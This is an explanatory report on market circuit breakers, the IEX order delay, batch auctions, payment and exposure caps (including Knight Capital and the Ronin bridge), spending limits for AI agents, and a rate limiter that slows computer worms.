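The quarter of funds with the largest jumps in trading volume were 7 times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest. The quarter that had lost the most standing orders were 5 times as likely to pause as the quarter that had lost the fewest. The strongest predictor was how closely a fund had moved with the S&P 500 over the previous 40 trading days. The quarter that moved most closely with the index were 21 times as likely to pause as the quarter that moved least closely with it. Investors who want to get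 out of the stock market quickly tend to sell funds that move closely with the index. Among Tier 1 funds, 51% of those holding US shares paused, against 4% of those holding bonds or commodities.

A fund's size and normal trading volume didn't consistently predict a pause. But Cornerstone found that only one of the 48 most heavily traded ETFs in its sample paused, so very heavy trading may give some protection that doesn't show up in a comparison across all funds.

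Gerig and Murphy also used their statistical model to rank the 20 funds most closely tied to the S&P 500, and the seven that paused ranked above the 13 that didn't. However, they had fitted the model to data that included those funds, and it used that morning's volume and standing orders, so nobody could have run it the night before. Across all 926 funds, it explained only about a fifth of the variation in which funds paused.

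### What changed afterwards

Many pauses on ordinary days came from a poor starting price. If no one traded a stock in its opening auction, its first reference price was halfway between the best bid and the best offer, which could be far apart for a rarely traded stock. From July 2016, under the plan's Tenth Amendment, the exchanges used the previous day's closing price instead.

Such stocks then paused less often but spent more time in long straddle states. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Long-Lasting Straddle States* (2017) concludes that these states had partly replaced the pauses. Between August 2014 and December 2016, excluding 24 August 2015, an average of 141 straddle states a day lasted five minutes or more. In over three-quarters of them, nobody traded. An exchange that counted only pauses would have overestimated the improvement. A pause ends in an auction that sets a new price,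 whereas more than half of the long straddle states led to another straddle state later the same day.

The exchanges also changed how stocks reopen after a pause. NYSE widened the range of prices allowed in its reopening auctions and began to extend pauses automatically when buyers and sellers were still too far apart. The exchanges agreed to make their reopening procedures more alike. The plan's Thirteenth Amendment, on which the SEC (2017) invited comments, dealt with reopening too.

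The bands seem to prevent some bad trades. Hughes, Ritter and Zhang, in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility*, found that large price swings that quickly reversed were rarer under the bands than before single stocks had any breaker. They compared different periods, so other changes in the market could account for part of this. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* summarises a study by Brogaard and Roshak that has a better comparison. The SEC had introduced the earlier five-minute pauses to one group of stocks at a time, so Brogaard and Roshak could compare stocks that had a breaker with stocks that didn't yet. They found that extreme moves were rarer and milder in stocks with a breaker, and they saw no sign of a magnet effect.

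The bands also depend on the computers that publish them. On 3 June 2024, a fault in the service that calculates bands for stocks listed in New York set off pauses in about 40 of them. Berkshire Hathaway's most expensive class of shares had been trading above $600,000 but showed a price of $185.10. A correct band would have blocked that trade. All the exchanges relied on the same service for the bands, so the fault affected every market. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled the Berkshire trades, and the shares didn't resume trading for nearly two hours.

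### Halting one market among several

European exchanges each set their own halts. If a stock's main exchange stops trading it, smaller exchanges can continue. In theory, sellers might then rush to whichever market is still open and overwhelm it.

*Market impacts of circuit breakers*, the European regulator's working paper, tested the effects of trading halts using a sample of 10,000 instruments from April to December 2016. It counted each security separately on each exchange where it trades. Nearly 8,000 of the instruments were stocks, and the rest were mostly futures, depositary receipts and ETFs. There were 8,896 halts on 3,360 instruments.

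Prices were significantly less volatile after a halt, and the halts didn't appear to stop prices from reflecting new information. But the gap between buying and selling prices widened, which made trading more expensive. As with the US halts of March 2020, some of the drop in volatility would probably have happened anyway. The researchers also had to treat all halts as alike, although exchanges set very different thresholds and only about half of them publish theirs.

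When the main exchange halted a stock, trading in it almost stopped on the smaller exchanges too. Those exchanges had no say in the halt and stayed open, but investors were waiting for the main exchange's auction to set a price. The researchers call this a "hidden" circuit breaker.

A US pause covers more, because it stops the stock on every exchange. But it doesn't cover the funds that hold the stock, and on 24 August much of the selling ended up in those funds, at prices that bore little relation to the value of what they owned. In both places, a limit on one part of a connected market disrupted parts it didn't cover, because it interfered with prices that traders had been relying on.

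Halting everything at once would avoid that, but on 24 August it would also have stopped the four-fifths of exchange-traded products that didn't trigger a pause. Cornerstone suggested that the SEC study narrower changes. The rules could exempt an ETF from pauses while most of the stocks it holds are trading normally, or let options on a paused fund keep trading if another active fund tracks the same index.

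## The IEX order delay

IEX, a US stock exchange, holds each incoming order for 350 microseconds (millionths of a second) before it takes effect. Traders call this delay a *speed bump*. Unlike halts and price bands, it lets trading continue. It is meant to protect investors from faster traders who exploit out-of-date prices.

### How fast traders exploit old prices

Some investors use *pegged orders*, whose prices the exchange adjusts as the market moves. For example, a pension fund might want to buy shares on IEX at the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer across all exchanges. If the best bid is $10.00 and the best offer is $10.02, IEX prices the fund's order at $10.01. If they then fall to $9.98 and $10.00, IEX has to lower the order's price to $9.99.

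According to Peng, Guo and Meng in *IEX's Speed Bump and Its Effect on Adverse Selection*, IEX needs about 300 microseconds to learn of a price change and reprice its pegged orders. Suppose a trader with better connections can get a sell order to IEX in 200 microseconds.

| Microseconds after the price change | Without a delay | With a 350-microsecond delay |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | The trader's order arrives, and the fund buys at $10.01 | The trader's order enters the delay |
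| 300 | IEX is ready to reprice the fund's order, but it has already traded | IEX moves the fund's order to $9.99 |
| 550 | | The trader's order arrives, and the fund is bidding only $9.99 |

Without the delay, the trader sells at $10.01, buys the shares back elsewhere at $10.00 and makes a cent a share. The fund has paid two cents more than the new midpoint. This is *latency arbitrage*, profiting from a price that is out of date because someone else's computers are slower. With the delay, the trader has nothing to gain, because even someone who learned of the change instantly would reach IEX's order book 50 microseconds too late.

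### What the coil delays

The delay comes from a box containing 61,625 metres (about 38 miles) of coiled optical fibre, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of the Application of Investors’ Exchange, LLC* (2016), the order that approved IEX as an exchange. Members connect in Secaucus, New Jersey, and their messages pass through the coil on the way to IEX's computers in nearby Weehawken. The effect is the same as forbidding anyone to put a computer less than 38 miles from the exchange.

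The coil delays new orders, changes and cancellations on their way in, and trade confirmations and IEX's own data feed on their way out. The outward delay helps investors who split a large order among several exchanges, because their orders can reach the other exchanges before fast traders see the IEX trade in that feed and react.

Price data from other exchanges doesn't go through the coil, and neither do IEX's reports to the public price feed. IEX reprices pegged orders inside its own system, so repricing isn't delayed either. The delay wouldn't work without these exemptions, because if IEX also had to wait 350 microseconds to see new prices, it would be as far behind the fast traders as before.

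IEX's delay only changes which machine acts first. It doesn't reduce the number of orders or give anyone time to think. People take about a fifth of a second to react to a signal, more than 500 times as long as the delay, so a delay on an AI agent's transactions would have to be far longer to let a person intervene.

The delay also does nothing by itself for an ordinary order at a fixed price. Suppose an investor offers shares on IEX at $10.00 and other exchanges move up to $10.01. IEX can't change the investor's price, so the investor has to send a new instruction, which goes through the same coil as a fast trader's order to buy. Both wait 350 microseconds, so IEX still processes first whichever one reached the coil first. The SEC used this example in its order, citing a letter from the economist Eric Budish.

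Pegged orders also remained exposed to traders who could predict a price change. Exchanges don't all change their prices at the same moment, so a trader who sees the first few change can guess that the rest will follow. An order suffers *adverse selection* when it buys just before the price falls or sells just before it rises. Peng and colleagues report that this happened to 3% of IEX's midpoint orders in January 2014 and 11% by July.

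IEX responded that November with a "crumbling quote" signal. It counts how many exchanges still show the best price and estimates whether that price is about to change. While the signal is on, IEX prevents some pegged orders from trading at the prices most favorable to the other side.

### The dispute over approval

IEX already used the coil when it opened as a private trading venue in October 2013. It later applied to become an exchange, partly so that other markets would have to respect its displayed prices. The US *trade-through rule* generally forbids a market to carry out a trade at a worse price than another exchange displays. But the rule protects only prices that traders can get immediately, and IEX deliberately delayed orders.

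CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, argued that a deliberate delay was incompatible with the rules and would obscure the best national price. The trading group Citadel (2016) objected that exchanges would be allowed for the first time to intentionally delay access to protected prices.

Rival exchanges and trading firms also complained that IEX was exempting its own repricing from a delay that applied to everyone else. The pegged orders that benefited were all hidden from other traders, and the critics feared that investors would hide more of their orders, leaving fewer displayed prices to show what a stock was worth. Displayed orders had accounted for only 8.76% of volume on IEX's private venue. IEX replied that displayed orders would trade before hidden ones at the same price, and that it expected the displayed share to rise substantially.

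The Modern Markets Initiative, an industry group, argued that the delay could also hurt ordinary investors. Someone who happens to sell to the pension fund just after the price change gets $9.99 with the delay but could have got $10.01 without it. The fund gains what the seller loses, whether the seller is a high-speed trader or another pension fund. The SEC replied that pegged orders are supposed to follow the current price and that every IEX member can use them.

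IEX also argued that other exchanges already gave some customers faster access. Bollerman, in *A NYSE Speed Bump You Weren’t Aware Of*, compared two ways of connecting to the New York Stock Exchange, one of which was 200 to 400 microseconds slower. Over the slower connection, IEX's routing service sometimes obtained as few as 84% of the quoted shares it tried to trade, compared with 97% after it switched to the faster one. Bollerman, a co-founder of IEX, had an interest in the outcome, but his figures suggest that a few hundred microseconds can determine whether an order succeeds. IEX's members all face the same delay and cannot pay to avoid it.

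The critics did win one change. Under IEX's original design, its routing service could send orders to other exchanges without going through the coil, which outside brokers couldn't do. IEX redesigned the service and added a second delay between the service and the order book, so that the service had no head start over those brokers.

The SEC approved IEX as an exchange on 17 June 2016. The same day, the SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Automated Quotations Under Regulation NMS* (2016) changed the meaning of "immediate" to allow a *de minimis* delay, one too short to impair "fair and efficient access" to an exchange's prices. In its announcement, the SEC (2016) said its staff considered any delay under one millisecond to be de minimis, and IEX's delay is about a third of a millisecond.

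### Repricing displayed orders

IEX later extended its protection to displayed orders through a new order type, *D-Limit*, which the SEC approved on 26 August 2020. If a fund displays a D-Limit order to buy at $10.00, the best price in the market, and the crumbling quote signal turns on, IEX moves the order to $9.99. The order normally stays there even if the predicted fall never comes. A seller whose order was already in the coil may have seen the fund's bid at $10.00, but it is $9.99 when the seller's order arrives.

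Critics call this *quote fading*. When the SEC approved IEX in 2016, it dismissed fears of unreliable displayed prices because IEX repriced only hidden orders. The objection was harder to answer in 2020 because D-Limit let IEX reprice displayed orders too.

The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Investors Exchange LLC; Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2020) sets out the September 2019 data that IEX relied on in its case for the change. The signal was on for an average of 1.64 seconds per stock per day, or 0.007% of trading hours, yet 33.7% of *marketable* orders, those priced to trade at once, arrived in those moments. Firms trading for themselves were more likely to trade against orders waiting on IEX when the signal was on, while brokers acting for clients were more likely to do so when it was off.

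These figures don't prove that the firms were exploiting out-of-date prices. The signal turns on when exchanges start to drop away from the best price, which can happen when someone buys on every exchange at once. Some of the orders may therefore have triggered the signal.

Citadel Securities, which carries out a large share of US retail investors' trades, made this argument against D-Limit. It reported that in May 2020 the signal was on when 15% of the retail-related orders it had sent to IEX to trade against waiting orders arrived. It said that to avoid triggering the signal, a broker would have to send its order to IEX first and hold back the rest. An anonymous commenter replied that Citadel chose when to send those orders, so their timing was not evidence of what retail investors needed.

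Citadel Securities challenged the approval in court and lost. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington found that the SEC had reasonably concluded that a de minimis delay doesn't violate the immediacy requirement.

IEX then applied the idea to options, which give the right to buy or sell a stock at a set price. Option values depend on the stock's price, so one movement in the stock can make many option prices out of date. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Investors Exchange LLC; Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (18 September 2025) approved an IEX options market with a short delay on incoming orders and quotes. An optional tool uses that time to protect registered *market makers*, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell, from trading at old prices.

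The dispute over the word "immediate" may soon matter much less for stocks, because the SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026) proposes to abolish the trade-through rule. That would end other markets' obligation under the rule to respect IEX's prices, even if traders could reach those prices immediately.

### What happened to trading

When IEX became an exchange in 2016, it moved stocks to the new exchange in stages, in alphabetical order by ticker symbol. A stock's place in the alphabet has little to do with how it trades, so researchers could usefully compare stocks that had moved with stocks still waiting, as Hu (2018) did in *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery*. Hu was an economist at the SEC, but the agency didn't endorse his findings.

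Trading costs fell on average, and more so for stocks that had already traded heavily on IEX. Adverse selection also fell. Markets Media's *SEC's Hu Says IEX Helps Market Quality* reports that Hu found no change in 28 stocks for which IEX's venue went dark.

The results on *price discovery*, how well prices reflect new information, were less clear. Price discovery improved on average, but in the 2019 revision of his paper, Hu found that past price changes had become better predictors of later ones in the stocks with the most IEX trading. This can be a sign that prices were adjusting to news more slowly.

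The coil had been in use since 2013, so the study can't isolate the effect of the delay. In 2016 IEX became an exchange and other markets had to respect its displayed prices, which sent more orders through the coil. Hu's results are good evidence that a market with a small delay can operate alongside others without raising trading costs, but weaker evidence that the delay itself lowered them.

Peng and colleagues compared IEX with nine other major US exchanges from January to March 2017. For small and medium-sized companies, IEX had some of the lowest adverse selection. For large companies, IEX did better than most exchanges when the researchers measured the price within five seconds of each trade, but not reliably over longer periods. Different exchanges attract different investors, so some of IEX's advantage may have come from who traded there. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect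 of the delay from that of the crumbling quote signal.

NYSE American, a sister market of the New York Stock Exchange, adopted a delay of the same length (Aldrich 2017, *Order protection through delayed messaging*). Zhu (2022) examined trading around the introduction of both delays and found that IEX's improved the market overall, while NYSE American's made little difference. IEX's delay had a larger effect on volatile stocks and on stocks traded at exchanges near IEX. A delay's length evidently doesn't determine its effect. How the exchange uses the extra time may matter more, though the two markets also differ in other ways.

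### Delaying only some orders

IEX's delay is *symmetric*, because it applies equally to every member's messages. An *asymmetric* delay slows only some orders, usually those that would trade immediately, so that market makers have time to change their prices.

An investor may be offering shares at $10.00 when other exchanges move to $10.01. An asymmetric delay holds up a fast trader's order to buy but not the investor's cancellation, so the cancellation can arrive first. This protects displayed orders without a signal like IEX's. But the delay also applies to an ordinary buyer who wants the shares at the advertised price, and the seller can withdraw the offer while that buyer waits.

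TSX Alpha in Canada delayed only some orders. In the United States, NASDAQ's PHLX exchange proposed a five-millisecond delay in 2012 for orders that would trade immediately, then withdrew the plan before the SEC ruled on it. Thomas Peterffy, chairman of Interactive Brokers, suggested a random delay for such orders in 2014, and his firm later supported a similar proposal from the Chicago Stock Exchange, according to Markets Media.

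Brolley (2018) used a mathematical model to study what happens when one exchange delays orders that trade immediately and another doesn't. Investors with better information move to the exchange without the delay. Market makers on the delayed exchange then lose less to informed traders, so the gap between buying and selling prices narrows there. The gap widens on the other exchange. Whether the market as a whole improves or worsens depends on where the speculators who might become informed are concentrated. A study of the delayed exchange alone could therefore find a real improvement but miss higher trading costs elsewhere.

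### Batch auctions

In 2015, Budish and fellow economists Peter Cramton and John Shim argued that latency arbitrage exists because exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive, so someone will always be first however fast everyone becomes. They proposed a different remedy, *frequent batch auctions*, in which the exchange collects orders for a short fixed period, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at a single price. The method resembles the auctions that reopen a stock after a halt, but the exchange repeats it all day.

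Suppose a price changes elsewhere 40 milliseconds into a 100-millisecond batch. A fast trader's order to buy at the old price arrives 0.2 milliseconds later, and the seller's cancellation arrives 0.3 milliseconds after that. An exchange that handled orders one at a time would complete the trade before the cancellation arrived. With batching, both messages arrive before the auction, so the cancellation takes effect and there is no trade.

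In a batch auction, being 0.3 milliseconds faster helps only if the news comes so late in the batch that the slower message misses the auction. With an auction every 100 milliseconds, that happens 0.3% of the time. Even then, if several fast traders want the same out-of-date offer, they have to bid against each other, so much of the profit goes to the seller. Batch auctions protect displayed and hidden orders alike, so they address the weakness that Budish pointed out in IEX's original design.

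Traders would wait up to a tenth of a second to learn whether they had traded, and prices on other exchanges could move in that time. A tenth of a second is 100 times the one-millisecond limit in the SEC staff's guidance, so under the existing rule other exchanges might not have to respect the auction's prices. Shorter batches would fit the guidance better but let faster traders keep more of their advantage. With one-millisecond batches, a trader who is 0.3 milliseconds faster would benefit 30% of the time.

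Currency markets, which the trade-through rule doesn't cover, have tried related methods. Peng and colleagues report that the trading platform ParFX began delaying each order by a random 20 to 80 milliseconds in April 2013, which makes a small speed advantage much less reliable. That August its competitor EBS began grouping orders for one, two or three milliseconds before matching them.

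## Caps on payments and trades

Banks, brokers and payment companies cap how much money a customer or program can move. Unlike speed bumps, these caps limit how much anyone can lose. Their effect depends mainly on which amounts count toward the cap.

A *per-transaction cap* limits the size of each payment or order. A *per-period cap* limits the sum over a day or a month, so it is a rate cap on value. An *exposure cap* limits how much money is at risk at one time. It resembles a total cap, except that repaying a debt or closing a trade frees up room. If someone spends all of a £3,000 credit card limit and then repays £1,000, they can spend another £1,000.

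### How small payments add up

A per-transaction cap that worked well enough for clerks may do very little when a program takes over their work. If a company caps each payment at £500, a faulty program that pays out £500 every second can still empty an account holding £100,000 in 200 payments, which take three minutes and twenty seconds. A clerk who spent three minutes on each payment would need ten hours to do the same damage, and a colleague would have time to notice.

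Adding other caps to the £500 limit changes the loss considerably:

| Caps in force | Lost after one minute | After one day | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| £500 per payment | £30,000 | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| The same, plus £2,000 a day | £2,000 | £2,000 | £60,000 |
| The same, plus £5,000 in total | £5,000 | £5,000 | £5,000 |
| All three | £2,000 | £2,000 | £5,000 |

With a daily cap, the loss depends on how many days pass before someone notices the problem. A total cap limits the loss however long that takes, but a program that works properly will also reach it eventually, and someone will then have to raise it. If staff raise it every month without checking the payments, it works as a monthly cap.

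Per-transaction caps help against single large mistakes, such as an extra zero in a payment, but they give little protection when a software fault, a thief or an AI agent can easily make many smaller transactions. An agent could split a large purchase into small ones, for example, as people have long split cash deposits to avoid bank reporting rules.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through millions of small trades. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) details the losses in findings that Knight neither admitted nor denied.

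Knight handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. An old feature of the router, called Power Peg, used a counter to stop sending orders once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to another part of the router, and nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked.

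In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders. It was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician didn't install the new code on one of the eight servers, and Knight didn't require anyone to check the work. As a result, on 1 August the setting started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

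The faulty code processed 212 customer orders. Without a working counter, it kept sending smaller orders after the customer orders had been filled. Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. The trades totalled over 397 million shares, an average of about 100 each, so a cap on the size of a single order would probably have let nearly all of them through.

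Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In another 74 stocks it had sold about $3.15 billion more than it owned. Its trading also affected other traders, as prices moved by over 10% in 37 stocks where Knight accounted for more than half of all trading.

Knight had a chance to find the fault before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m., its computers sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the open, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account that held unmatched trades. But their monitoring tool sounded no alarm, didn't display the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. Technicians tried to fix the router while it was still trading, and in doing so removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which started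 Power Peg on those as well.

The account had a $2 million limit. At that morning's average rate, Knight's positions grew by that much in less than a second. But the limit wasn't connected to the router, so orders kept going out. Knight also had no firm-wide exposure cap that could block orders automatically. It could have built one, since one of its trading groups already had strategies that shut down when their profits and losses passed a set limit.

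A firm-wide cap alone might still have allowed a large loss, because a firm of Knight's size needs room for its ordinary business. Knight would have reached a $500 million cap in about three and a half minutes and, assuming that losses grew in proportion to positions, would have lost around $35 million. A cap that subtracted Knight's short positions from its long ones would have counted only $350 million at the end, although the firm had $6.65 billion at risk. A small cap on the one account would have worked much faster, provided that it counted both long and short positions in full and could stop the router.

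### What the market access rule requires

The SEC had already adopted a rule against this kind of failure. Its *market access rule*, from November 2010, applies to brokers that send orders directly to exchanges, whether for customers or for themselves. Their systems have to block:

- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a credit or capital limit set in advance;
- orders outside set limits on price or size, judged one at a time or over a short period;
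- orders that appear to be duplicates.

Brokers also need controls to ensure orders comply with other trading rules. The rule combines all three kinds of cap but leaves brokers to choose suitable amounts.

The system has to make these checks before it sends an order. Knight's main monitoring tool recorded trades only after they had happened, and the position limits for its trading groups did not count orders that were still waiting to trade. Suppose a trader has a $10 million limit, already holds $9 million of shares and sends ten orders for $1 million each at once. A check that counts only completed trades passes all ten, so the trader may end up with $19 million of shares, while a check that also counts waiting orders passes only one.

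The checks also have to come late enough in the process. Knight had several controls that examined orders before they reached the router, but the router itself created the bad orders. Knight had one price control at the router, which kept orders within 9.5% of the best market price. It didn't cover orders that arrived before the open for the opening auction, as the 212 orders did.

The rule had been in force for about a year when Knight failed. The firm's compliance staff had listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but hadn't considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks accidentally traded on test data, and it fixed only the system involved. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule (SEC, 2013). The penalty was less than 3% of what the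 router fault cost the firm, so the trading loss was a much stronger reason to install a cap.

### The Ronin bridge before and after a limit

A *blockchain bridge* lets people move digital money between two blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain together. Players of the online game Axie Infinity use a blockchain called Ronin. They can deposit ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, with the Ronin bridge and receive matching tokens on Ronin. When they return the tokens, the bridge releases the ether. In early 2022, the bridge released ether whenever five of nine *validators*, the computers that approve transfers, had signed the withdrawal.

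On 23 March 2022, an attacker used five stolen signing keys to forge two withdrawals. According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, the withdrawals emptied the bridge of 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital token worth one dollar. Locke (2022) put the total value at around $622 million. Four of the keys belonged to Sky Mavis, the company behind the game. The fifth belonged to a separate organisation that had once let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf, and nobody had revoked the permission.

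According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), Sky Mavis discovered the theft six days later, on 29 March, after a user complained that he couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether. A later Ronin post gives 29 March as the date of the theft. The company had no proper system for tracking large outflows, and the bridge's software allowed withdrawals of any size without human approval.

When the bridge reopened in June 2022, Ronin introduced what it called a circuit breaker, with three levels of approval:

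| Size of withdrawal | Approval required |
|---|---|
| Under $1 million | 70% of validators |
| $1 million to $10 million | 90% of validators |
| $10 million or more | 90% of validators, and a seven-day review with human approval |

It also capped total withdrawals at $50 million a day. The cap reset at midnight, though an administrator could reset it sooner. Withdrawals that people had reviewed didn't count towards it.

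Ronin later expressed the limits in tokens. According to Ronin's *Withdrawal limits*, withdrawals of at least 4,000 ether or 2 million USDC require human review, and unreviewed withdrawals are capped at 4,500 ether and 2.5 million USDC a day. Ronin called the same figures its initial setting in an older version of the documentation, which suggests that they already applied in 2024.

A real attack tested the Ronin bridge's limits on 6 August 2024. The Block's *Ronin bridge pauses amid $11.8 million outflow to MEV bot white hats* (2024) reports that someone withdrew about 3,996 ether at 9:37 a.m. UTC and nearly 2 million USDC at 10:11. Ronin paused the bridge at 10:15, when it still held more than $850 million. The people responsible were *white hats*, who look for security flaws to report them. They returned the money, and Ronin paid them a $500,000 reward.

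An upgrade that day had caused the flaw. Beosin's *Ronin Bridge Security Analysis Audit* (2024) found that it had failed to set the weight of each operator's vote, so the bridge miscalculated how much approval a withdrawal needed. In Beosin's tests of the unrepaired software, withdrawals with fake credentials succeeded. But the software could also lock a large withdrawal until a separate account released it. That lock didn't depend on counting votes, which is probably why it still offered protection when the vote check failed.

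Ronin said that its limit had "effectively prevented further damage". The amounts support this, because both withdrawals were just below the level that required human review. But that level works as a per-transaction cap, so an attacker could have got around it with repeated 3,996-ether withdrawals. The daily cap would have prevented this, because after the first withdrawal it left room for only 504 more ether that day. Ronin didn't say which limit it meant, and the daily cap may never have blocked a withdrawal, since the white hats may have stopped by choice.

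The two events also differed in ways unrelated to caps. The FBI attributed the 2022 theft to Lazarus Group, North Korean hackers who had no intention of returning the money. In 2024 the white hats alerted Ronin, which paused the bridge 38 minutes after the first withdrawal. Ronin had also changed its rules to require 70% approval. The five of nine keys stolen in 2022 would have fallen short of that, so the earlier attack might have failed even without a cap on withdrawals.

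Fast discovery mattered in 2024 because the cap resets every day. The 2022 theft took six days to discover. If an attacker had taken the full allowance for that long in 2024, the bridge would have lost 27,000 ether and 15 million USDC, about 16% of the ether and 59% of the USDC stolen in 2022. The attacker could also have withdrawn other tokens, which have their own daily caps.

### Holding suspicious payments

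Banks can delay a suspicious payment even if it is below any cap. Most transfers between British bank accounts arrive within seconds, which helps criminals who trick people into sending them money. A bank normally has to complete a transfer by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 have let banks hold some payments until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order.

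A bank can use this power to delay a payment only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. It must also need the time to contact the customer or someone else, such as the police. It has to tell the customer about the delay and cover any resulting interest or charges. Ordinary payments are therefore not delayed, but the hold protects only victims whose payments look suspicious to the bank.

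Unlike IEX's delay, a hold of several days gives a bank employee time to phone the customer, who may then realise that the supposed police officer or investment adviser was a fraudster. But if a faulty AI agent sent a thousand suspicious payments and each took ten minutes to investigate, bank staff would need about 167 hours to clear them. It would be quicker to suspend the agent's account and review the payments as a group.

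### Spending limits for AI agents

Payment companies have begun building spending limits into the tools that let AI agents buy things. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, relies on *mandates*, digitally signed records of what the user has authorised. Users can approve the exact goods and price when they are present for the purchase, or sign instructions in advance that include a maximum price and an expiry date. For example, someone might tell an agent to buy two concert tickets when they go on sale, for no more than £150 in total.

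Visa and Mastercard both announced payment services for agents in April 2025. Each gives the agent a substitute card number that the network can restrict or cancel without replacing the customer's card. Visa also said customers could set spending limits.

Agents can also pay with *stablecoins*, tokens such as USDC that are meant to keep a fixed value in ordinary money. The usual standard for Ethereum tokens lets an owner give another account an *allowance*. Each payment reduces the allowance, so it works as a total cap. Many applications have asked for an unlimited allowance to avoid repeated requests, which leaves the owner with no cap. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase offers a version that renews the allowance after each period, which makes it a rate cap.

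Separate limits can add up to more than the user intended. Twenty mandates of £100 each authorise £2,000. A card company can cap the combined spending on its card, but it can't count what the same agent spends from a stablecoin wallet. To limit the agent's total spending, the user has to route every payment through one account with one cap, which works much like the shared token bucket in Microsoft's toolkit.

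A cap also doesn't show whether the agent is spending the money well. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) argue in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* that rules engines, software that checks trades against fixed rules, restrict what a system may do but don't detect whether its behaviour has changed since the firm tested it. A purchasing agent that gradually starts choosing worse suppliers could waste its whole budget every month without breaking a limit. For trading systems, they propose continuous monitoring and an automatic shutdown based on signals from inside the model.

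Many firms may have no caps on either payments or trades. In Aldridge and Krawciw's survey, 88% of finance professionals reported no working governance framework for AI agents, though this was a LinkedIn poll that anyone could choose to answer. Firmer evidence comes from their check of regulatory filings, in which 24 of the 75 large US money managers that disclosed using AI reported a formal policy for governing it.

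Each firm sets its exposure cap from its own positions and can't count a competitor's, so these caps also don't account for the risk that many firms' agents make the same trade. In a simulation with two artificial trading agents, Aldridge and Krawciw found that crowding raised the risk of joint heavy losses from 39.2% to 79.3%. The data were synthetic, so the percentages don't describe a real market.

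## Limiting new connections to slow computer worms

A computer worm is a program that copies itself between machines over a network with little or no human help. Each infected machine searches for others to infect, so the number of copies can grow very quickly. In January 2003, the Slammer worm infected an estimated 75,000 machines in 30 minutes, before most administrators could have responded.

Williamson had already proposed an automatic limit for this kind of attack in *Throttling Viruses* (2002). His *virus throttle* restricts how often a computer can connect to machines it hasn't contacted recently. An infected computer tries to connect to as many different machines as possible, while an ordinary one makes fewer connections, mostly to the same machines, such as its mail server. For *Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (2003), Twycross and Williamson built the throttle at HP Labs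 in Bristol and tested it on real worms.

Antivirus programs of the time mostly compared incoming files with "signatures" of known viruses, and someone had to write a signature for each new virus. The throttle doesn't need signatures because it only monitors outgoing connections. It stops an infected machine from passing a worm on, but doesn't prevent the machine from being infected.

### How the throttle works

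The throttle intercepts every request to open a connection. It keeps a *working set* of up to five recently contacted addresses and a *delay queue* of requests that have to wait.

1. A request to an address in the working set goes out immediately.
2. If the address is new and the working set has a free place, the request also goes out immediately and the address joins the set.
3. If the set is full, the request joins the delay queue.
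4. Once a second, the throttle releases the request at the front of the queue, along with any others for the same address. That address replaces the oldest one in the set. If the queue is empty and the set is full, the throttle removes the oldest address, which makes room for one new connection.
5. If the queue reaches 100 requests, the throttle blocks all further connections from the machine.

This is a rate cap of one new address a second, much like a token bucket that holds a single token, with an exemption for recent addresses. The queue also helps detect worms. If a worm tries 20 new addresses a second and only one request leaves the queue in that time, the queue grows by 19 a second and reaches 100 in just over five seconds. In ordinary use, Twycross and Williamson rarely saw more than a handful of requests waiting.

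Small false alarms do little harm because the throttle only delays requests. If someone opens a web page that draws on 12 servers the computer hasn't contacted recently, the throttle holds up most of the requests and the last goes out about 11 seconds late, but the page still loads. If the throttle discarded the extra requests, parts of the page might be missing. The designers could therefore set a strict cap without being certain what normal behaviour looked like.

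A false halt is much more disruptive, because it stops the machine from opening any new connections. A file-sharing program that tries to contact 150 unfamiliar machines at once would trigger a false halt immediately.

### Tests on one machine

Twycross and Williamson measured how long the throttle took to shut down an infected machine. They used Nimda, a real worm from 2001, and a harmless test worm whose speed they could set. They also tested Slammer, which spreads without opening connections, so they used a version of the throttle that counts individual packets.

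| Worm | Attempts per second | Time to shutdown | Connections let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test worm | 20 | 5.44 seconds | 5 |
| Test worm | 40 | 2.34 seconds | 2 |
| Test worm | 100 | 0.91 seconds | 1 |
| Nimda | 120 | 0.25 seconds | 1 |
| Slammer | 850 | 0.02 seconds | 0 |

The slower worms stopped when the queue should have filled, but the fastest ones stopped sooner. At a steady 120 attempts a second, Nimda would have needed 0.84 seconds to fill the queue. It may have sent its requests in bursts. Twycross and Williamson also give its speed elsewhere as about 200 attempts a second, but even at that rate, filling the queue would take half a second.

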